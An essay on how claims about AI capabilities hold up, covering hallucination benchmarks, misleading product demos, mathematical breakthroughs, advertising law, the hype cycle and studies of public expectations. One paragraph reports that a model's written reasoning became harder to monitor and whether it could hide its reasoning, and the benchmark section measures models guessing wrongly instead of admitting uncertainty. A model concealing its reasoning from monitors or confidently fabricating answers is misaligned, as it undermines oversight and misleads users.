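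The human score also depends on the scoring rule, because people can finish a game but lose points for every extra action they take. ARC Prize notes that people can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

The result is impressive under either rule. The games were unfamiliar, and with OpenAI's settings Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

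### How often a model guesses

The internal test on which Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% isn't the only one of its kind. In September, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model. Its test, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions from many fields, and it defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know", counting only the questions it doesn't get right.

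In November, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 50% in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's models did much better, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI had improved a great deal since GPT-5.6 Sol, which guessed 92% of the time. The rate rose from 51% to 59% between the two Astras, but the newer one may not be worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October.

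A high rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Together with the guessing rates, this implies roughly the following for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
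| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus would rank first in an advertisement that quoted only the share of right answers, but it gives about two extra wrong answers for every extra right one. That is worthwhile for someone who is brainstorming and can check the ideas later, but not for someone looking up a drug dose.

### A video, a freelancer and ten open problems

In December 2023 Google released a six-minute video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. Someone draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures, and a voice comments immediately, as if it were watching. Google told Bloomberg that its staff had given the model still images and written prompts. The model had given answers much like the ones in the video, but not in a live conversation. Gemini appears to recognize rock, paper, scissors from the moving hand, but according to Google's account of how it made the video, staff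 showed the model all three gestures together and added the hint that it was a game.

Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel, went through the footage and found that Devin hadn't delivered what the client had asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in files it had created. In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI reported that, over a month of use, Devin had succeeded at three of 20 tasks, failed at 14 and had unclear results on the other three.

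Cognition had also published a more modest benchmark result. Devin fixed 13.86% of a sample of the bugs in SWE-bench, compared with about 2% for the previous best unassisted system. In Answer.AI's test, Devin completed 15% of the tasks. Answer.AI used different tasks, and only 20 of them, so the close match is partly luck. Still, someone who relied on the benchmark rather than the video would have had roughly the right expectations.

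When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared it to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Within hours, users were posting examples of its simple mistakes, such as miscounting the b's in "blueberry". Altman said the software that picks a model for each question had failed for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

GPT-5's score in that chart, 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, left out 23 of the 500 problems because OpenAI couldn't run them on its own systems. Counting those as failures would lower the score to 71.5%, below the 74.5% Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1 on the full set. Counting them all as failures is harsh, since GPT-5 would surely have solved some, but its claim to first place depended on them. Later tests, such as METR's, showed that the model was strong but had ordinary limits.

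Two months later Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom's website listed the problems as open, which meant only that he didn't know of a solution. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Finding forgotten papers is useful work, and the post probably would have drawn little objection if it had described the work that way.

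### Claims that held up

By then, two AI companies had already made large mathematical claims that held up. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition's coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's answers and published the proofs so anyone could check them.

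The unit distance proof of May 2026 is the clearest success. The claim was precise, and outside mathematicians had checked the proof before OpenAI announced it. They published a companion paper alongside the announcement, co-written by Bloom, who had objected to Weil's post seven months earlier.

A newer launch had more mixed results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better coding. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, the new Astra scored no higher than its predecessor and the new Sol scored three points lower, mostly because Sol left key facts out of its answers to questions about software. Both models improved on the firm's general index. Altman said OpenAI had more work to do on making them nice to work with. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the new Astra solves extremely hard problems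 but struggles to work out what the user wants.

### When a company disagrees with itself

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, citing an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. In November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, or the use of AI to help build new models, a major factor in recent gains.

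The two statements could both be true. Google released two more models between them, and AI may have helped more with those. AI's help could also have kept progress steady as further gains became harder to find, which would make it a major factor even though progress didn't visibly speed up. But the statements had different purposes, since a company has to address fast-improving AI as a risk in a safety report and can present it as an achievement in an interview. The index is internal, so outsiders can't check either version.

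OpenAI has a milder case of the same problem. Bubeck tells people to read a model's chain of thought if they want to see it reason. But when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. The warning went against the company's interest, which is a good reason to believe it. However, Bubeck was talking about a different model, and OpenAI says Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

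### What advertising law has reached

US law requires advertisers to have evidence for an objective claim, such as "98% accurate," before making it. Vague boasts that no reasonable buyer would take literally, known as puffery, are mostly exempt. "The world's most intelligent model" is probably close to puffery.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law, has mostly pursued small companies that made specific claims. In September 2024 it announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, hardly better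 than chance. According to the FTC, Workado had trained or tuned the program to work only on academic writing. Its failure on other text is much like that of a model that does well on familiar problems but fails on altered ones.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, has dealt with larger firms. It can only recommend changes, though it can refer a company to the FTC if it refuses. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple stop or change its claim that Apple Intelligence was "available now", since several of the advertised features, including a much smarter Siri, weren't. In June 2025 it reviewed Microsoft's claim that up to 75% of users said its assistant Copilot made them more productive. The NAD accepted that Microsoft's study showed what users believed, but not that it showed they were more productive. Such beliefs can be badly wrong, as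 in METR's trial, published the following month, where developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

In December 2025 the FTC also reversed an earlier enforcement action. It cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI. The Rytr case concerned what the tool could be used for, not exaggerated claims about its abilities, so the cancellation is weak evidence of how the agency would treat another case like Workado's.

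None of these cases tested whether a leading model "reasons". Such a case would be difficult to bring because the FTC would need a definition of reasoning that the model demonstrably failed to meet, and researchers don't agree on one. The law works best against the most exact claims, which gives companies some reason to prefer words like "thinking" to numbers.

### Which claims to believe

The best-known claims about what these systems can do compare as follows:

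| Claim | Outside check before the announcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's live conversation, 2023 | No | Google had put it together from still images and text |
| Devin's freelance job, 2024 | No | Devin didn't do what the client asked |
| Devin's 13.86% on SWE-bench, 2024 | No | Close to what users later found |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Yes | Held |
| GPT-5 as an expert in any subject, 2025 | No | Too broad |
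| Ten Erdős problems, 2025 | No | Solutions already published |
| Unit distance proof, 2026 | Yes | Held |
| Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Yes | Held, with OpenAI's settings |

Every claim that outsiders had checked beforehand held up, but eight famous cases are far from a random sample. Companies probably invite outsiders mainly when they are already confident, which makes the invitation itself useful information.

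The Devin score shows that a claim can hold without such a check if it is exact enough for others to test. The score was also modest, and a company has little reason to invent a failure rate of 86%. A company's reputation is a much poorer guide to whether its claims are true, since OpenAI made both the worst and the best of the mathematical claims within seven months.

A single announcement can also mix claims with very different levels of support. When OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, outsiders could check every line of the mathematics, but they had to take the company's word that the model had no special training for mathematics and no software to search through proof strategies. OpenAI suggested that a model which can sustain a complicated argument would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That may well be right, but a geometry proof is weak evidence for it, because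 in those fields a wrong step may show up only when an experiment fails or a patient gets worse.

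## How expectations form among people with different technical knowledge

AI companies' announcements reach mathematicians, programmers, investors and people who have used chatbots only for simple tasks such as finding a recipe. Their expectations of future AI depend partly on the general mood about the technology and partly on the few answers they have seen a model give. People in business often explain the mood with the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995.

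### A curve that ends in success

The curve shows how expectations of a new technology rise and fall over time. Gartner divides it into five stages:

1. At the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. At the peak of inflated expectations, more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof.
3. In the trough of disillusionment, the excitement wears off, and early users report poor performance and low returns.
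4. On the slope of enlightenment, early users see some benefits and others work out how to adapt the technology to their needs.
5. On the plateau of productivity, more users see real benefits and the technology becomes mainstream.

In the 1990s, futurologists predicted that within a couple of years people would do all their shopping online. The stock market crashed in 2000 and 135 big dotcom companies failed, but telecoms firms had already paid for the fiber-optic cables that the internet needed.

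Linden and Fenn (2003) wrote in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* that most technologies would "inevitably" follow the hype cycle. Anyone who believes this can treat a disappointing year as a stage on the way to success, so it matters whether the claim is true.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) tested Gartner's hype cycle using the company's own records of where it had placed dozens of technologies over the decades. Perhaps a fifth of them went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough of disappointment, about six in ten never came out. If both estimates cover the same technologies, about 50 of every 100 fall into the trough and 20 of those recover, while the other 50 never fall in. Cloud computing, for example, became common without a bust, while home 3D printers boomed, then collapsed and haven't recovered.

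Other evidence is mixed. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found incongruities. But Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites a 2020 study of 151 technologies in which most followed the general shape. Researchers can get different answers depending on how they treat technologies that drop out of sight and how closely a path has to match the curve. Gerard, a critic of the model, quotes the investor Michael Mullany, who concluded in 2016 that the typical technology doesn't follow it and that people think otherwise because they remember the ones that did.

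Gartner no longer treats recovery as certain. Its analyst Mark Raskino says in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that some things never leave the trough, that a technology may change its name on the way out, and that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years. A cycle that started in 2022 could therefore end as late as 2052. These concessions are sensible, but they leave very little that could prove the model wrong.

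### Two slumps in a year

Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, has had more than one slump since ChatGPT came out in 2022. In August 2024, *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) described a fall from favor that would be painful but not bad. The Economist reported that month that shares in the Western companies leading the AI boom had fallen 10% since their July peak. Only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods or services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. In early September, *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (Hiltzik, 2024) described companies that had rushed into AI for fear of missing out and found that "usefulness is elusive". OpenAI released o1 a week later.

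The next slump came in mid-2025. In July, Gartner (2025) announced that generative AI for procurement, or company purchasing, had entered the trough because many organizations were getting uneven returns. It partly blamed fragmented, low-quality data in the companies' own purchasing systems. In August, GPT-5 disappointed many users. But two companies' models had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July, and over the following 15 months the length of task that the best models could complete rose from a couple of hours to about a week.

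So the models' abilities kept growing while enthusiasm fell. This is consistent with the hype cycle, which describes expectations, but it means that a trough is weak evidence of what the models can do. Gartner (2026) reported that by October 2026 companies' worries about generative AI had shifted from the models' abilities to the reliability of applications and the return on investment. Only 17% of organizations had deployed agents, and Gartner expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. It published these figures on 1 October. The quasi-Riemann proof came five days later, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came before the end of the month.

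AI as a whole fits Gartner's curve badly, since it had a boom in the 1960s and winters in the 1970s and 1990s, and researchers' interest was falling again as late as 2020. Gartner treats generative AI, agents and AI for procurement as separate technologies, each with its own cycle. That could be used to defend the curve, but with enough separate curves, one will always fit.

### Judging a model like a job applicant

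Most people form their expectations of a model by trying it on something, seeing how it does, and guessing what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this step from one answer to another the human generalization function and set out to measure it.

Each person in the survey estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

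For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. Seeing a right answer about a sitcom, for example, didn't affect what they expected in arithmetic. The changes they did make were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that had changed someone's mind and one that hadn't, a small language model trained on the survey picked out the first 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would react more often to a wrong answer (an average probability of 46%) than to a right one (32%). For instance, people's confidence in a model's chemistry rose little after a right answer to an easy question about color, but fell after a wrong one.

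These are reasonable ways to judge a person. Someone who can do multivariable calculus has nearly always learned single-variable calculus first, and arithmetic long before that. An LLM doesn't learn in that order, and its skills needn't depend on one another as a person's do. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out what share of extra income a household would spend, then got a line of arithmetic with small numbers wrong. It also kept track of who was playing which position in a soccer match, then failed a nearly identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would answer the second question correctly.

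A better model can give someone worse results if it leads her to trust it with questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose someone has ten questions of each kind. She sees that the first model is limited, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets ten right answers. The second model impresses her, so she gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. She is better off with the second model if wrong answers do little harm, but worse off if they could do serious harm, as a wrong medical dose could.

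To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's confidence matched the models' results:

$$\text{score} = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the person's confidence that it will, and $\alpha$ is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. They averaged this over many questions and divided by the highest possible value, so that a perfect match scores 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first of eight models, with 0.569. When $\alpha$ was 99, which suits someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much weaker Alpaca 7B with 0.392.

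That reversal is smaller than it sounds. With such a large $\alpha$, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. So people would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed and 61% confident in Alpaca on the ones it failed. This one-point gap could easily be chance, because it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a program estimated the confidence. It is more worrying that people would have been about 60% confident in wrong answers from either model.

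The models in the study are now very old, and people may have learned since then, but models' abilities are still uneven. The models that were proving famous theorems in November 2026 still sometimes miscounted coffee mugs. Someone who sees only the proofs or only the miscounts will expect too much or too little of them. If people react more strongly to wrong answers than to right ones, a viral screenshot of GPT-5 miscounting the b's in "blueberry" may well lower expectations more than a correct calculation raises them.

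### Who wants to use it

Seven studies by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, mostly found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it. In the researchers' four polls, about 64% to 74% of respondents expected the opposite. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, who all said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

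One compared 27 countries, using a survey from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Each doubling of a country's score for AI skills went with about six percentage points less agreement with favorable statements about AI, or just under four after allowing for differences in human development. In the other studies, people took a quiz of 17 or 25 questions about AI. The last column shows how their willingness to use AI, or their reported use of it, changed with each extra right answer:

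| Participants | What they rated | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments, 1 to 5 | −0.05 |
| 401 people on Mechanical Turk | How often they had used AI in the last six months, 1 to 5 | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 people on Prolific | General openness to AI products, 1 to 7 | −0.04 |
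| 1,099 people on Mechanical Turk | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.05 |
| Some of 1,006 people on Toluna | The same preference, for tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.12 |
| The rest of that group | The same preference, for tasks that don't | +0.08 |

The size of the effect varies a lot between samples. In the representative American sample, people who scored one standard deviation above average on the quiz were nearly a point less keen on AI than people who scored one standard deviation below, and quiz scores accounted for about 10% of the differences between people. In the Prolific sample, the gap was less than a fifth of a point, and quiz scores accounted for about 0.5% of the differences.

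Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who believes that it takes a sense of humor to predict whether a joke is funny will be more amazed that a machine can do it than someone who knows about pattern matching. People with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe, and these feelings statistically explained the link. The last two rows of the table fit this account, because a machine that does calculations doesn't seem magical.

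The people who knew less also rated AI as less capable and feared it more. The study therefore shows that wanting to use AI is different from believing that it works well, since people can be drawn to it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. It doesn't show that knowing less makes people overestimate AI.

Careless answers might explain part of the result. Someone who clicks at random does badly on a quiz and averages 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer in the Mechanical Turk survey of past use was about 1.8, so random clickers would have looked like enthusiastic users who knew little about AI. Carelessness could also produce the reversal in the last row if most people's honest answers fall above the midpoint for one kind of task and below it for the other. However, attention checks removed some careless people, and the link in the Mechanical Turk survey remained after the researchers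 controlled for general knowledge, on which random clickers would also have scored badly.

If the magic account is right, companies have an incentive not to explain AI. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies market to less knowledgeable people and emphasize what seems magical, and warn that explaining AI may make it less appealing. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for teachers and marketers, notes that such marketing could lead customers to overestimate what AI can do, and raises the question of where the line should be.

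### What each group has seen

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In surveys from 2024 that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of 5,410 American adults. Fewer experts also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (39%, compared with 64% of the public). Both questions were about AI's effect on society, so the answers don't show which group judged the models' abilities more accurately. Someone who expects AI to take most jobs may think more highly of its abilities than someone who expects it to take few.

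Software developers use AI heavily but don't trust it much. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but more developers distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). This attitude is reasonable for people who run the code and see the errors. But daily use doesn't guarantee good judgment. Developers in METR's early 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

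People who say they have tried the same model may have seen it perform very differently. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, depended heavily on its memory settings. Someone on a free plan, which may provide a smaller model or less reasoning, can honestly report that AI fails at a task on the same day that a paying customer sees it succeed. Staff at the AI companies see models that nobody else can use, so their optimism may rest on better evidence. But they also have a financial interest in being optimistic, and they can misread what they see, as Kevin Weil did when he mistook solutions GPT-5 had found in old papers for new ones.

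### A top ten list, 34 days early

On 16 April 2026, Thomas Bloom posted a list called "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on his website. AI had solved several of the easier problems, and some people had concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and that nobody had bothered to try them. Bloom wanted to correct them, so he chose problems that mathematicians had studied hard for decades. The unit distance problem, for which Erdős had offered $500, was the only one from discrete geometry.

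OpenAI announced its solution 34 days later. Bloom writes in his part of the paper by Alon and colleagues that he had expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten problems eventually, but not within a month. Few people knew the subject better, and he was right that the problem was important and that people had worked on it seriously, but he was wrong about the timing.

Gowers believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and thought it likely that someone would eventually prove it, because Guth and Katz had already come close to proving one of its consequences. The conjecture said that among $n$ dots, no distance can occur much more than $n$ times. Since there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of dots, this would mean that the number of different distances is not far below $n$. But the conjecture was false, and a false statement can still have true consequences.

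He also bet in that paper that AI's progress in mathematics would not level off soon, and that models would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The forecast was good, but in August he was surprised again, by a result in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The number of people needed to guarantee such a trio is 6 with two kinds of relationship and 17 with three. OpenAI's model proved that with $k$ kinds, the number eventually outgrows every exponential in $k$. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see that settled in his lifetime. He had expected rapid progress in general but had not been able to predict which problems would be solved.

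Experts can also expect too much of AI. On the evening he mistook the disproof for a proof, Gowers wondered whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, had tried ChatGPT's Pro 5.5 version only briefly, but wrote after the unit distance proof that it was hard to overestimate AI's potential effect on mathematics. Events so far have supported his view, but he formed it much as the people in the Vafa survey formed theirs, by generalizing from a few striking successes.

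### One proof, several readings

News of the unit distance proof can mislead different people in different ways. Someone who reads only the headline learns that AI has solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years. A person who could do that could surely also fill in a tax return, so this reader may trust a chatbot with one. But the proof is weak evidence that a chatbot can do tax returns, which depend on current rules and on facts the user may forget to mention.

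Another reader might give the problem to a free chatbot, get nonsense, and decide that OpenAI had exaggerated. This would be a fair test of the chatbot but not of OpenAI's claim, because a different, unreleased model found the proof, and even that model often failed.

A developer whose agent has just broken a login page could also find it hard to believe that a model that can't keep 11 access checks consistent wrote a long proof in number theory. But the geometry problem had an exact statement, and everything needed to solve it was in the literature, while the login page depended on requirements that nobody had written down. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show that the model can safely take over the login page.

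Specialists in combinatorial geometry knew far more, but their knowledge misled them about how hard the problem was. According to Alon, everybody in the field had thought about it. They took 80 years of failure as a sign that the problem needed a major new idea. But most of those attempts were to prove the conjecture, which was impossible because it was false, so the failures were much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to find a counterexample.

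People at OpenAI could see how the model performed before anyone else, and their claim about the proof was right. But when they suggested that it would also help in biology and medicine, they were generalizing from one success to other tasks, as did the people Vafa and colleagues studied, although those at OpenAI knew the model much better.

### What might correct expectations

There are few experiments on how to improve people's judgment of AI. Tully and colleagues ran an extra study that encouraged people to base their decisions on capability and efficiency. This seemed to weaken the link between knowing little about AI and wanting to use it, but they describe the evidence as only directional, meaning it pointed that way but wasn't firm. The study also measured willingness to use AI, not whether people's expectations became more accurate.

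A model's own explanations may make matters worse. In an experiment that Kambhampati's group described, people who saw a model's chain of thought were more likely to accept its answer even when it was wrong. Vafa and colleagues suggest that interfaces could show users where a model does well before they decide which tasks to give it, and they call for tests of how this changes people's generalizations. Listing the model's failures might also help, since people react more to failures, but it could discourage them from using the model for tasks it does well.

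Anyone with a particular job in mind can avoid much of the guessing by trying the model on that job many times. Suppose that a shopkeeper wants a model to read invoices. If it reads one correctly, that means little, because a model that gets half of them wrong would pass such a test half the time. If it reads 50 typical invoices in a row correctly, she has learned a good deal more. A model with an error rate of 6% would manage that with a probability of only

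$$0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$$

so the true rate is probably lower. She would have to repeat the test when the company changes the model, and it would tell her nothing about whether the same model can draft her lease.
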